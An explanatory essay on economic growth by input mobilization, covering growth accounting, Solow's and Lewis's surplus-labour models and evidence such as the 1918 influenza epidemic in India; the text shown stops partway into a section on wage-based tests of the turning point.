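# Surplus labour and input mobilization in fast economic growth, from East Asia to self-building robots

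## What does it mean to grow by adding inputs?

An economy grows by input mobilization when it puts more labour, schooling and capital to work. It can also grow by getting more out of the workers and machines it already uses, and nearly every growing economy does some of both. Economists began to dispute the proportions in the 1990s, when several argued that Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan had grown at around 8 per cent a year for decades mainly by adding inputs. The distinction has since come up in a more speculative debate about how fast an economy could grow if robots did human work and could also build more robots.

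A growth rate does not show where the growth came from. Alwyn Young's *A Tale of Two Cities* (1992) reported that income per person rose by about 6 per cent a year in both Hong Kong and Singapore between 1960 and 1985, with better use of inputs contributing substantially in Hong Kong and almost nothing in Singapore. Two imaginary economies, each with output growing 8 per cent a year, show why the source matters. The input-led economy expands its capital by 12 per cent a year and its workforce by 4 per cent. The efficiency-led economy expands its capital by 8 per cent and its workforce by 1 per cent, and gets the rest of its growth from using both better. On the standard model of growth, the input-led economy will eventually slow to little more than 2 per cent a year if its workforce growth drops to 1 per cent, while the efficiency-led economy can keep growing at 8 per cent as long as its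 methods keep improving at the same pace.

### Dividing growth among its sources

Growth accounting is the method economists use to separate the two kinds of growth. It starts from a production function, a formula that links an economy's output to its inputs:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, the goods and services the economy produces in a year, valued at constant prices. K is capital, such as machines, buildings, roads and software. L is labour, which the simplest accounts measure as the number of workers or hours. More careful accounts also allow for skill. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), sorts hours by the age, education and sex of the worker and weights each group by its share of the total wage bill, so that a better-schooled workforce counts as more labour. The exponent α is a number between 0 and 1. Because the two exponents add to 1, doubling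 both capital and labour doubles output.

That leaves A, total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined inputs. The more familiar labour productivity is output per hour worked. Paul Krugman (1994), in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, illustrates the difference with a man digging a ditch. If he swaps his shovel for a bulldozer, he digs faster, but only because he has more capital, not because he has become more efficient. His labour productivity has risen, but TFP need not have changed.

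Taking logarithms of the production function and differentiating with respect to time turns it into a statement about growth rates, where g stands for the growth rate of whatever follows it:

gY = gA + α gK + (1−α) gL

Official statistics record the growth of output, capital and labour. They also record capital's share of national income, which equals the weight α if firms pay each input what an extra unit of it adds to output. Michael Sarel (1995), in *Growth in East Asia*, puts α at about one third. The examples here use 0.4.

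In the input-led economy, capital growth of 12 per cent contributes 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 percentage points to output growth, and labour growth of 4 per cent contributes 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Together they account for 7.2 of the 8 points of output growth, and the remaining 0.8 is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). The same calculation gives TFP growth of 4.2 points in the efficiency-led economy.

| Growth, per cent a year | Input-led economy | Efficiency-led economy | United States, 2025 |
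|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 8.0 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Capital | 12.0 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| Labour | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Explained by inputs | 7.2 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| TFP | 0.8 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

(The American figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.) The input-led economy grows three times as fast as the United States, but its TFP grows no faster.

TFP growth is calculated as a remainder, so errors in the other terms carry over into it. If capital's share were 0.3 instead of 0.4, inputs would explain only 6.4 points of growth in the input-led economy, and TFP growth would double to 1.6 points. The remainder also includes more than technology. The OECD, which calls it multifactor productivity, lists changes in how hard firms run their equipment, economies of scale and measurement error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adds the movement of resources from one use to another, which matters a great deal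 where people are leaving farms for factories. The economic historian Moses Abramovitz called the remainder "a measure of our ignorance", and *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* uses the phrase to contrast him with the more optimistic Robert Solow.

### Why capital alone runs into diminishing returns

Krugman gives an example with a constant workforce. Each worker starts with $10,000 of equipment and produces $10,000 of output a year. Equipment earns a return of 40 per cent, and the country invests 20 per cent of its income. In the first year it adds $2,000 of equipment per worker, which yields another $800 of output, so output grows by 8 per cent. By the time equipment per worker has doubled to $20,000, output has reached at most $14,000, and the return on new equipment has dropped to perhaps 25 or 30 per cent, because the twelfth bulldozer on a building site adds less output than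 the first. Investing 20 per cent of income now produces growth of 5 or 6 per cent.

Krugman made up the later returns, but the production function gives nearly the same answer. With α at 0.4 and no change in TFP, growth is 5.3 per cent when capital has doubled, after a little over four years. Although the country sets aside a fifth of its income throughout, growth falls to 3.5 per cent when capital has quadrupled, in year eleven, and to 2.3 per cent when capital has reached eight times its starting level, in year twenty-one.

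Investing more would not prevent the slowdown. Suppose a twin economy invests 40 per cent from the start, instead of 20 per cent. It grows at 16 per cent in the beginning, twice as fast, but it also accumulates capital faster, so its returns drop sooner. After a hundred years the twin is about 55 per cent richer, but it is growing by 0.64 per cent a year, practically the same rate as the first economy's 0.62 per cent.

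The general result comes from Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956). Solow lets the workforce grow at a constant rate n, set by population and by nothing else in the model, and lets the economy invest a constant share s of its output, net of wear and tear. Write k for capital per worker and f(k) for output per worker. Then

change in k = s f(k) − n k

The term s f(k) is new capital per worker, and n k is the amount needed each year to give new workers as much capital as existing ones have. As k rises, f(k) flattens out because each extra machine adds less, while n k rises in a straight line. With the production function above, the two must meet, and at that point capital per worker stops changing. Capital, labour and output then all grow at the rate n. A higher investment share moves the meeting point to a higher k, and so to a higher income per worker, but leaves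 the final growth rate at n. With α at 0.4, doubling s eventually raises income per worker by 59 per cent. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), Solow said that a developing country that permanently raises its saving rate must grow faster "for a while", but that the lasting growth of output per worker depends entirely on technological progress.

If TFP grows steadily at rate gA, the model's long-run growth rate becomes n + gA/(1−α). The forecasts for the two imaginary economies use this formula, with workforce growth down to 1 per cent. The input-led economy's growth rate tends towards 1 + 0.8/0.6, or 2.3 per cent. The efficiency-led economy's long-run rate is 1 + 4.2/0.6, or 8 per cent, the same as its current rate.

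A growth account can mislead when read as a list of causes. In the efficiency-led economy, capital accounts for 3.2 of the 8 percentage points of growth, but most of that capital exists only because better methods kept raising the income out of which people invest. If TFP growth stopped, the economy's growth rate would fall towards 1 per cent, well below the 3.8 per cent attributed to inputs.

Krugman's claim that income per person can keep growing only if output per unit of input rises is slightly too strong, as Solow's own paper shows. Solow gives an example of a production function in which machines can produce something without workers. The return on capital still falls as machines accumulate, but never below a certain level, and if the economy invests enough, income per worker rises forever without any improvement in technique. How well machines can replace workers therefore determines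 whether diminishing returns slow growth or stop it. For the economies of the 1950s or the 1990s, it was reasonable to assume that machines without workers produced very little.

### Catch-up growth and frontier growth

An economy that already uses the best known techniques can raise its TFP only as fast as people find better ones. Economists call this frontier growth, and it is slow. Charles Jones shows in *The Facts of Economic Growth* that output per person in the United States has grown at a nearly steady 2.0 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century.

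Catch-up growth is the faster growth open to a poorer economy that can adopt techniques used elsewhere. Outside such episodes, income per person does not typically grow by more than about 3 per cent a year, according to Nicholas Crafts's *East Asian Growth Before and After the Crisis* (1999). Crafts distinguishes two gaps that a country can close. It has less capital and schooling per worker than the leaders, which it can remedy by investing. It may also have lower TFP, because it lags in technique, allocates resources poorly or produces on too small a scale. Historical cases of catch-up usually involve closing both gaps, in differing proportions, so we cannot tell how much of a country's growth comes from adding inputs just from knowing that it is catching up.

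Growth through efficiency does not necessarily last for ever either. American total factor productivity (TFP) grew by an average of 0.9 per cent a year between 1987 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. An economy with TFP growth of 4.2 per cent a year is almost certainly borrowing techniques from abroad, and its growth will slow when there is little left to borrow. An economy that grows by adding inputs may slow long before that, while it still has most of those techniques left to adopt.

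### Increases that can happen only once

Input-led growth often looks better than Solow's model would allow, because two of its sources are shares that are rising. One is the share of the population at work. Suppose it rises from 30 to 50 per cent over twenty-five years. Labour per person then grows by about 2 per cent a year, which adds 1.2 points to yearly growth in income per person. To get the same boost over the next twenty-five years, the share would have to reach 83 per cent, and over the twenty-five after that, an impossible 139 per cent. The share stops rising long before then, and the boost ends. Krugman notes a similar rise in Singapore, where the employed share went from 27 to 51 per cent between 1966 and 1990. Falling birth rates can account for part of such a rise, because for some decades they leave fewer children for each adult of working age. Crafts cites an estimate that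 this change added 1.5 to 1.9 points a year to East Asian growth while it lasted, through both labour and saving.

Raising the share of income that goes into investment has similar limits. Take an economy whose capital is worth two and a half years' output. If it invests 10 per cent of its income, its capital grows by 4 per cent a year and contributes 1.6 points to growth. If it invests 40 per cent, capital grows by 16 per cent and contributes 6.4 points. A second fourfold increase is impossible because it would take 160 per cent of income. Growth also slows if the share stays at 40 per cent, because capital is growing faster than output. Once capital is worth five years' output, investing 40 per cent of income expands it by only 8 per cent a year. At ten years' output, the rate falls to 4 per cent, the same as when the economy invested 10 per cent of its income.

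### When labour expands in step with capital

All of this depends on capital growing faster than labour. If both grow at 8 per cent, the accounting identity gives output growth of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 8 = 8 per cent, with no TFP growth. Each new machine has a new worker to run it, so the twelfth bulldozer is as useful as the first, and the return on capital stays the same.

Solow covers this case in a section on rigid wages near the end of his 1956 paper. If firms can hire as many people as they like at a fixed real wage, they take on workers until one more would add no more to output than the wage. This fixes capital per worker, and therefore output per unit of capital. Capital, employment and output then all grow at a rate equal to the investment share times output per unit of capital, so the investment share does set the growth rate for as long as workers remain available at that wage. If capital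 is worth two and a half years' output, investing 20 per cent of income produces growth of 8 per cent a year, and investing 40 per cent produces 16 per cent.

Writers on poor countries concluded from older growth models that an economy with spare labour could double its growth by doubling its saving. Solow recalled in his Nobel lecture that this recipe had sounded implausible to him, though he could no longer remember why. His objection holds for an economy at full employment. But in an economy with a large reserve of workers available at a constant wage, as in Arthur Lewis's model of development, the recipe works until the reserve runs out. For example, a sector that starts with a tenth of a constant workforce and adds 8 per cent to its staff each year needs thirty years to employ everybody. Then wages start to rise, capital per worker rises with them, and diminishing returns set in.

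In Solow's model, new workers come only from population growth, so an economy cannot refill its reserve of labour. He knew this was an assumption. He and Paul Samuelson had earlier studied an economy in which every good helps to produce every other, and steady expansion was always possible. A footnote in the 1956 paper explains that the newer model can behave differently because in it "capital cannot be used to produce labor."

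## How does surplus labour keep growth fast in Lewis's model?

Arthur Lewis's *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954) describes countries where employers can hire as many workers as they like from the existing population. Employers invest their profits in new capital, hire more workers at the same wage to use it, and so make more profit to invest. Growth can stay fast until the spare workers run out.

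Lewis thought this described Egypt, India and Jamaica, but not Britain, north-west Europe, or parts of Africa and Latin America where male workers were scarce. In a memoir, *Development Economics in the 1950s* (1984), he recalled that the idea came to him while walking down a road in Bangkok in August 1952. He had been trying to work out why profits had taken a rising share of income in industrialising Europe, and he realised that he only had to drop the usual assumption of a fixed supply of labour.

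### Who counts as surplus

Lewis divides the economy into two sectors. The capitalist sector, which may include state-owned businesses, uses reproducible capital, such as machines and buildings, and usually hires workers for profit. The subsistence sector is everything else, and its output per person is lower because people work with hardly any capital. This division differs from the one between industry and farming, since a sugar plantation belongs to the capitalist sector and a city street trader to the subsistence sector.

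Many of the people capitalists could hire are farmers. Lewis describes family holdings so small that if some members took jobs elsewhere, the rest could cultivate the land just as well by working harder. Towns often have twice as many casual workers, such as dockers, porters and jobbing gardeners, as the work requires. Petty traders crowd the markets and make only a few sales each. Employers also keep servants and messengers they hardly need, partly for prestige and partly because dismissing them would break custom. In Barbados, 16 per cent of the population was in domestic service.

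Women working at home are another large source. In 1939, 52 women had paid work for every 100 men in Lancashire, compared with 15 in South Wales, and Lewis put the difference down to the jobs on offer. Finally, he counts population growth, because development itself causes much of it. Better transport, public health and medicine bring the death rate down from around 40 per thousand to around 12, long before the birth rate falls. In his memoir, Lewis judged that population growth had turned out to be the dominant source. Development economists in the 1950s had expected populations to grow by 1.5 per cent a year, but the actual rate was 3 per cent.

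Lewis's argument concerns unskilled labour. He accepted that an expanding economy might run short of electricians or engineers, but he considered such shortages temporary because capitalists or their governments would train more.

Later debate about Lewis was largely about the marginal product of labour, the output that one more worker adds. Lewis believed it was negligible, zero or negative in large parts of an overpopulated economy, but his model does not require this. Labour supply is unlimited, in his sense, as long as more people want capitalist jobs at the going wage than employers wish to hire. A farmer who grows something worth half that wage is as ready to leave as one who grows nothing. Kirkpatrick and Barrientos (2004), in *The Lewis Model After Fifty Years*, quote his 1972 reply to critics that it is enough if the worker adds more output in the new job than is lost in the old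 one. By 1979 he was avoiding the phrase "surplus labour", saying that it caused "emotional distress".

Lewis also distinguished between removing an hour of work and removing a person. Gollin (2014), in *The Lewis Model*, quotes a 1968 paper in which Lewis denies that an hour's work is worthless anywhere in the subsistence sector, but maintains that India or Egypt could move about a tenth of its unskilled subsistence workers elsewhere without a significant loss of output. Both can be true if the people who stay work longer. Five relatives who each work six hours a day on the family farm supply thirty hours of work a day. If one leaves, the other four can supply the same thirty by working seven and a half hours each.

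### How subsistence earnings fix the wage

An employer has to pay the fifth person on a farm more than the little he adds there, because families share what they grow. Suppose the five produce 500 kilograms of grain and eat 100 each, although the fifth adds only 20. He will not leave for a job that pays 20, or even 90, because he already consumes 100 at home. So the farm's average product, not the marginal product, sets the lowest wage that will attract him. Tenant farmers are in a different position, because landlords in crowded countries tend to raise rents until tenants keep only what custom regards as a bare living. Lewis thought it made little difference which mechanism applied, since either gives employers a large supply of workers at a roughly constant wage.

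Capitalist employers usually pay at least 30 per cent more than the minimum. Part of this gap only covers higher rents and transport costs in towns. Lewis suggests that people may also want compensation for giving up an easier-going life. He also suggests that an experienced worker is worth more than a new recruit from the country, and that town workers acquire tastes and a social standing that employers come to recognise in their pay. Trade unions may widen the gap, but Lewis also observed it where there were no unions.

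Because wages follow subsistence earnings, employers gain when peasants stay poor. Lewis writes that plantation owners have no interest in seeing new seeds or techniques reach the peasants, and use their influence in government accordingly. He accuses every imperial power in modern Africa of impoverishing the subsistence economy by taking land, forcing people to work or imposing taxes that drove them into capitalist employment.

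### Profit, reinvestment and more hiring

As in Solow's example of a fixed real wage, employers hire until the last worker adds just enough output to cover the wage. The earlier workers all add more than they are paid. Lewis calls the total difference the capitalist surplus, and most of it is profit.

If the owner spends the profit on more equipment, hiring more workers becomes profitable again, and employment grows at the same rate as capital. Each machine still earns as much profit as before, so more machines bring in more total profit, and the owner can invest more in the next round.

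Lewis traces this reasoning to a dispute between Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century. Malthus asked whether the profit rate, meaning profit as a share of capital, would fall so far as capital piled up that owners would stop investing. Ricardo replied that with unlimited labour they could always find workers for more capital. Lewis agreed that this was correct on Ricardo's assumptions. Solow's economy invests a share of all its output, whereas Lewis's capitalists invest out of profits. The growth rate of the capitalist sector is therefore

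growth rate = share of profits reinvested × (profits ÷ capital)

The profit rate can even rise. If engineers find a better way to spin cotton, the mill still pays a wage set by what people earn on farms, so nearly all the gain goes to the owner. Lewis saw no need to separate the effects of new capital from those of new knowledge, because better methods usually require new equipment, both raise profits and employment, and he doubted that anyone could reliably separate them using statistics. Growth accounting does separate them, so an economy could follow Lewis's model closely and still have high TFP growth if its new factories also brought in better techniques. Gollin points out that growth by adding inputs does not show that Lewis was right, because Solow's model also allows an economy to grow by adding workers and capital.

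Lewis cared most about how this loop affects saving. He said the central problem of development was to explain how a country goes from saving 4 or 5 per cent of its income to saving 12 to 15 per cent. His explanation was that profits take a larger share of national income, not that people become thriftier. Owners of industry reinvest their profits, while wage and salary earners save very little anywhere, and landlords, who receive a large part of income in crowded countries, spend most of it on consumption. The profit share rises automatically as the capitalist sector expands at a constant wage. On this view, poor countries save little because their capitalist sector is small. The state can also be the owner. Lewis estimated that the Soviet Union went from saving 5 per cent of its income to probably 20 per cent, with the state collecting the surplus through a tax on sales.

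Bank credit can speed this up. Surplus workers can build roads and irrigation channels with simple tools, so a government that pays them with newly created money gets new capital without taking anyone away from making consumer goods. Prices rise at first, because the new workers spend their wages before the channels water any crops. Lewis gives the example of capitalists who invest an extra £100 a year on credit, earn a profit of £20 a year on each £100 and save half of it. After ten years they save an extra £100 a year, which pays for the investment without further credit. Lewis later lost faith in this method. He recalled in his memoir that Latin American governments had created plenty of money in the 1950s and had got rapid inflation and little new capital.

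Gollin criticizes two assumptions behind the loop. The first is that only capitalists invest productively, which conflicts with what economists have since learned about how households save and invest. The second is that capital stays in the capitalist sector. A little equipment ought to raise output a great deal where people have almost none, so owners should want to lend some to peasants or set up businesses among them. Lewis says scarce capital should not be spread thinly over all the labour, and that lenders and investors stick to the trades they know, but Gollin thinks Lewis never properly explains why such a profitable opportunity persists.

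### How quickly the surplus runs out

Suppose, for example, that capital in the capitalist sector is worth three times the sector's yearly output, that profits are 40 per cent of output, and that owners reinvest all of them. If we ignore wear and tear, owners each year add capital worth 0.4 of a year's output to a stock worth three years' output. Capital, employment and output in the sector therefore all grow by 0.4/3, or 13.3 per cent, a year.

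If the sector starts with a tenth of the workforce, and the workforce grows by 2 per cent a year, the sector's share rises by about 11 per cent a year, and it employs everybody after a little over twenty years. If the workforce grows by 3 per cent a year instead, this takes about twenty-four years. Reinvestment matters much more. If the workforce grows by 2 per cent a year but owners consume half their profits, it takes just over fifty years.

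We can extend the example to the whole economy by adding Lewis's gap between subsistence and capitalist wages. Suppose each person in the subsistence sector produces and earns 1 unit a year, while capitalists pay each worker 1.3. Wages are 60 per cent of output in the capitalist sector, so output per worker there is about 2.2. We assume that subsistence output falls by a full unit for each person who leaves. This is cautious, since Lewis thought the loss might be close to zero.

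| Year | Share of workforce in capitalist sector | Investment as share of national income | Growth of national income over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 17% | 12.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 29% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
| 15 | 49% | 26.9% | 6.1% |
| 20 | 82% | 36.4% | 7.5% |

The capitalist sector grows at a constant rate, but the whole economy grows faster as that sector becomes a larger part of it. Workers' pay stays constant within each sector, so average income grows only because people move to better-paid jobs and because profits increase. On the same figures, the country saves between 4 and 5 per cent of its income when the capitalist sector employs 5 or 6 per cent of the workforce, and 12 to 15 per cent when it employs 17 to 22 per cent. The rise in saving that Lewis wanted to explain therefore takes little more than a decade and doesn't require anyone to become thriftier.

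The turning point comes when the surplus is used up and further expansion makes wages rise. In the example, capital is still growing by 13.3 per cent a year at that point, but employment can now grow by only 2 per cent a year. With the production function used for the earlier growth accounts, output growth drops to about 6.5 per cent, then to 4.5 per cent after ten years and 3.6 per cent after twenty, and it continues to fall towards 2 per cent. Wages, which had been flat for two decades, rise by about 4.5 per cent a year at first. *A Lewis Model of Economic Development*, an online simulation in which owners also reinvest all profits, likewise produces exponential growth in the modern sector followed by a slowdown. In the simulation, a lower subsistence wage brings the turning point forward because it leaves more profit to invest.

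### What stops the process

Lewis expected most successful countries to exhaust their surplus labour eventually. His rule of thumb was that investing 3 per cent of national income provides jobs for 1 per cent more people, so a country that invests 12 per cent can keep up with population growth of 4 per cent. When he wrote, populations rarely grew faster than 2.5 per cent. But he thought expansion could stop much earlier if wages rose so far that owners had no profit left after their own consumption. Ghosh, in *The metamorphosis of Lewis's dual economy model*, argues that Lewis was mainly interested in such obstacles, and that later economists overlooked them when they turned his account into a system with a definite outcome.

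Wages can rise early in four ways:

- The subsistence sector shrinks in absolute numbers, so that fewer people share its output and each of them has more.
- Food becomes dearer in terms of the goods that capitalists sell.
- Peasants become more productive, perhaps by copying capitalist methods or by using new irrigation works.
- Workers in the capitalist sector come to expect a better standard of living, and unions or conscientious employers give it to them.

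Rising wages do not prove that the surplus has gone. Hu (2014), in *On the Shoulders of W. Arthur Lewis*, points out that if the farmers who stay behind keep the food their departing relatives used to eat, their incomes rise from the start, and employers have to pay more even though the farms could still spare many more people.

Lewis considered rising food prices the most interesting danger. If capitalists produce only manufactures and peasants grow the food, each new factory worker increases demand for food, which the factories do not produce. If workers spend half their wages on food and its price rises by 20 per cent relative to manufactures, employers must raise wages by 10 per cent, measured in manufactures, to keep workers as well off as before. In the example above, wages then take 66 per cent of output instead of 60, profits fall to 34 per cent, and the sector's growth rate drops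 from 13.3 to 11.3 per cent. This is why Lewis thought that industrial and agricultural revolutions always go together.

Better farming only partly solves the problem, because more productive peasants have more to eat at home and so want a higher wage before they will leave. Capitalists gain only if the price of food falls enough to outweigh this. People do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so a larger harvest can lower its price more than proportionately, which helps employers. But demand from a growing population of factory workers pushes the price back up. Governments have sometimes forced farmers to give up the gains. Lewis notes that farm productivity in Japan doubled between 1880 and 1910, and that higher rents and taxes took much of the increase from farmers. This paid for investment and kept wages low. The Soviet Union did much the same with heavy taxes on collective farms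 and high prices for manufactured goods.

Ranis and Fei (1961), in *A Theory of Economic Development*, thought Lewis had neglected agriculture and worked out what happens to the food supply as people leave farming. Take 100 farmers who grow and eat 100 units. If 20 leave and the harvest stays the same, the remaining 80 eat 80 units and can send 20 to the towns, one for each person who left. If each departure instead reduces the harvest by half a unit, the harvest falls to 90, leaving only 10 units for the same 20 people. Food then becomes more expensive, and industrial wages have to rise. Ranis and Fei call the start of this stage the "shortage point" and identify it with Lewis's turning point. Wages rise faster after a later "commercialization point", when one more farm worker adds as much output as the customary farm wage and landlords start competing with factories for workers.

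Ranis and Fei's analysis qualifies Lewis's claim that the marginal product need not be zero. He was right that people will leave farms where they produce something, as long as the wage is high enough. But unless farming improves, paying the same real wage starts to cost more as soon as their departure reduces the harvest. Ranis and Fei therefore treat rising farm productivity as one of two things that can postpone the turning point. The other is population growth, which adds to the surplus.

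Land and raw materials can also run short while workers remain plentiful. Ricardo feared that even if capitalists could hire any number of people at a constant wage, rising rents would eventually leave them little profit. Lewis took this possibility seriously and named natural resources, along with capital, as the real bottlenecks to expansion. But he was less certain than Ricardo that rents must rise everywhere. He wrote that development makes city land enormously more expensive, but that its effect on rural rents depends on how quickly farming improves, which Ricardo and Malthus had both badly underestimated.

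### How capitalists escape scarce labour

When a country passes its turning point, its neighbours still have surplus labour, so its capitalists can bring in workers from those countries or send capital to them.

Immigration has to be very large to hold wages down. Lewis thought that 100,000 Puerto Ricans moving to the United States each year would have a negligible effect on American wages. But with free immigration from India and China, he argued, American wages could exceed Asian ones only by the cost of moving plus the usual gap between capitalist and subsistence earnings. Profits and total output would be higher, but American workers would be worse off. Trade unions in rich countries therefore press governments to restrict immigration, and Lewis expected them to do so quickly.

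Exporting capital meets less resistance. Suppose wages are rising in country A while country B still has surplus labour. If A's owners build their next factories in B, demand for workers in A stops growing and wages there stop rising. If the two countries had identical resources, wages in A could not rise again until investment in B had used up B's surplus labour.

Lewis was cautious about how much capital would move, because real countries differ. A new factory needs power, transport and suppliers, so it may earn more in a country that already has plenty of capital. Investors also prefer places with rich, untouched resources. This was his main explanation for why most capital exported over the previous hundred years had gone to the Americas and Australasia rather than to India or China. He could not rule out that capital naturally flows to places that already have it.

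When capital moves abroad, its effect on workers at home depends on what it produces. Foreign investment in the 1850s could reduce demand for British workers' labour but still leave them better off if it made their imports cheaper. Workers in the poorer country gain jobs, but not higher wages, as long as surplus labour lasts and farming for local consumption stays unproductive. In Lewis's example, sugar output per acre had roughly trebled in seventy-five years, yet sugar workers still went barefoot and lived in shacks because growers could hire as many people as they wanted from poor farms. Most of the benefit went to buyers abroad through cheaper sugar.

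Using up the surplus labour in one tropical country would not change this, because capitalists could move on to another. Lewis concluded that wages in these countries would have to rise more or less together. For this part of his analysis, he treated the world as a single closed economy, with no outside supply of labour.

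## How much surplus labour was there, and how is its movement counted?

Lewis's model requires a large number of people who could leave their old sector without reducing its output much. Economists have looked for them in epidemic records, household surveys and wage series. They have mostly found work of low productivity, and very little that adds nothing to output.

### The influenza test in India

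The influenza epidemic of 1918–19 killed millions of people in India but left land, ploughs and draught animals untouched. Theodore Schultz, who doubted that farm labour was ever worthless, used it as a natural experiment in *Transforming Traditional Agriculture* (1964). If some farm workers had added nothing to output, the survivors should have cultivated as much land as before.

Schultz estimated that the epidemic had reduced the farm workforce by about 8 per cent. He then compared deaths with changes in the area sown in ten provinces. The total area sown fell from 265 million acres in 1916–17 to 228 million in 1918–19, but the monsoon also failed in 1918, so 1919–20 is a fairer comparison. That year farmers still sowed about 10 million acres, or 3.8 per cent, less than before the epidemic. If labour has an exponent of 0.4 in the farm production function, losing 8 per cent of it should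 reduce output by a little over 3 per cent. The fall in area was therefore about what one would expect if the people who died had been as productive as other workers, and Schultz concluded that the figures did not support the idea that labour had a marginal product of zero.

Amartya Sen replied in 1967 that the epidemic was a poor stand-in for migration. A family that lost three of its four workers could not farm all its land, while neighbours who had lost nobody had more workers than they needed. Until land changed hands, the area sown would fall even in a district with plenty of surplus labour. A factory that hires one person from each of many families does not cause this problem. Sen also thought 1919–20 was much too early to look for an adjustment, since the 1921 census showed that the epidemic was not yet over.

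Brown's *The Influenza Pandemic of 1918 in Indonesia* (1987) reports a different outcome of the same epidemic in Java and Madura, where smallholders planted a larger area in 1919 than in 1917, continuing the growth of earlier years. Brown suggests that either the farms had surplus labour or people came in from other work to replace the dead. Schultz's result is good evidence against the crudest version of the theory, in which farms could lose any worker without producing less. It is much weaker evidence against Lewis's version, in which employers draw workers away gradually and the workers' families have time to rearrange the work.

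### Why output can hold up when people leave

Sen (1966), in *Peasants and Dualism with or without Surplus Labor*, had already worked out what has to be true for a family to lose a worker and keep its harvest. Mohajan (2016), in *Amartya Sen’s Peasant Economies*, restates the model in detail. A family has n members, of whom m work. They put in L hours altogether and produce Q(L), which rises with L but at a diminishing rate. They share both food and work equally, so each member eats q = Q/n and each worker puts in l = L/m hours. The family chooses L to make

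n U(q) − m V(l)

as large as possible, where U is the satisfaction a person gets from income and V is the burden of work. At the best choice,

Q′(L) = V′(l) / U′(q)

The left side is the output of one more hour of work. The right side is what Sen called the real cost of labour, the extra output needed to make that hour worth working.

When one worker leaves, the right side does not change if an extra hour is no more tiring than before and an extra kilogram of grain is worth as much to the family as before. L must then stay the same too, so the others make up the missing hours. The harvest does not fall, even though an extra hour of work would still add to it, since Q′(L) equals a positive real cost. Lewis defended this combination in 1968.

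How much output falls when a worker leaves depends heavily on how burdensome extra hours are assumed to be. In a simple example, a farm has five workers, its output rises with the square root of total hours worked, and grain always has the same value to the family. If extra hours are no more burdensome than earlier ones, losing one worker does not reduce output. If the burden of an extra hour rises in proportion to the hours a person already works, output falls by 7 per cent. If nobody can work longer at all, it falls by 11 per cent. Even that is only about half of the average worker's 20 per cent share of output.

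Hunger can also produce the same result. Basu's *A Theory of Surplus Labour* assumes that badly fed labourers do less work per hour. Higher wages would make them stronger, but a landlord who hires different people each day has no reason to pay more, because the benefit comes later and probably goes to another employer. Suppose a 50 per cent higher wage would eventually let labourers do 80 per cent more work per hour. If enough of them leave for the city to raise wages by that much, each unit of work costs landlords about a sixth less, so they use more of it and the harvest grows. This can happen only while wages are below the level at which a unit of work costs least, and it does not happen if each employer gets the full benefit of the higher wages he pays.

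In the model, the amount of surplus labour also depends on how it is defined. Suppose 100 workers produce 50 units, 90 produce 55, and 80 produce 50. The usual measure is the largest number who could leave without reducing output below its original level, which is 20. Basu prefers the number who could leave before output peaks, which is 10. Under the usual measure, once ten workers have left, the surplus is zero rather than the expected ten, because further departures would reduce output below 55.

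### Estimates from farms and households

Lewis guessed that India could spare about a tenth of its unskilled workers outside the capitalist sector. Foster and Rosenzweig (2010), discussed by Gollin, calculated from farm sizes that roughly 20 per cent of India's farm workforce was surplus. Indian farms are too small to use labour efficiently. Larger farms would need fewer workers per acre, and the gain in efficiency would make up for the output of those who left. But these workers could leave without reducing output only after farms were combined, which would require changing whatever has kept them small, perhaps land law or poor credit markets.

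Household surveys offer less support for the idea of idle workers. In these surveys, almost every able-bodied person in a poor country does some kind of work, often several kinds, and the work nearly always yields a return, though a low one. Gollin suggests that this return may overstate what the work is worth to the economy as a whole. One more roadside popcorn seller in Kampala earns something for the family, but mostly by taking customers from other sellers. A survey of that family would show a positive marginal product even if the city's total sales did not change.

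Mark Rosenzweig tested rural labour markets more directly in 1980. In the standard theory of competitive labour markets, a higher wage encourages people to work more, but it also makes wage earners richer, and richer people want more leisure. This second effect should be stronger for landless households, which live entirely on wages, so their hours should respond less to a wage increase than those of families with land. Indian data mostly agreed with this prediction. Ranis (2012) replies in *Labor Surplus Revisited* that Rosenzweig was studying hours of work within farming at one moment, whereas the surplus-labour model is about movement between sectors over decades. The reply is fair, but it means that evidence of this kind can never refute the model, so the case for surplus labour needs other evidence.

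### The gap between farm and non-farm work

The most obvious evidence of surplus labour is the gap in output per worker. Gollin, Lagakos and Waugh (2011), in *The Agricultural Productivity Gap in Developing Countries*, report that the average non-farm worker in a developing country produces four times as much as the average farm worker. Taken at face value, this means a farm worker who moved to a non-farm job would produce four times as much.

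Part of the gap reflects differences between the workers. People outside farming tend to work longer hours and have more schooling. For example, if they worked 25 per cent more hours and their schooling made each hour 40 per cent more productive, these differences would account for a ratio of 1.75 and reduce a gap of four to 2.3. Gollin and his co-authors made such adjustments with household surveys, which they also used as an independent check on output. Hu reports that in the 2014 version of their study, the remaining gap is about two in the typical country and larger in the typical developing one. They found this remaining gap "puzzlingly large".

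A twofold gap in average productivity still does not mean that the next person to leave a farm will double his output. The ratio of average products equals the ratio of marginal products only if labour receives the same share of output in both sectors. Migrants may also differ from the people who stay in ways that years of schooling do not capture.

Comparisons across countries suggest that poor countries are furthest behind in farming. Gollin cites estimates that farm workers in a country near the top of the world income ranking produce 45 times as much as those in a country near the bottom, while non-farm workers produce about four times as much.

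The gap doesn't measure surplus labour either. Hu points out that it persists in the richest countries, which no longer have surplus labour in Lewis's sense. Moving people out of farming can therefore raise total output long after employers have to pay rising wages to attract them, so a large reallocation gain shows that labour is more productive elsewhere but not that it is available at a constant wage.

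### When did the surplus run out?

Wages provide a more direct test of that. Ranis, who had developed Lewis's model with John Fei in 1961, compared farm wages with output per farm worker in nine countries. He argues that if families customarily share what they grow, wages should rise only slowly while output per worker climbs. The turning point comes when wages start to keep pace with productivity.

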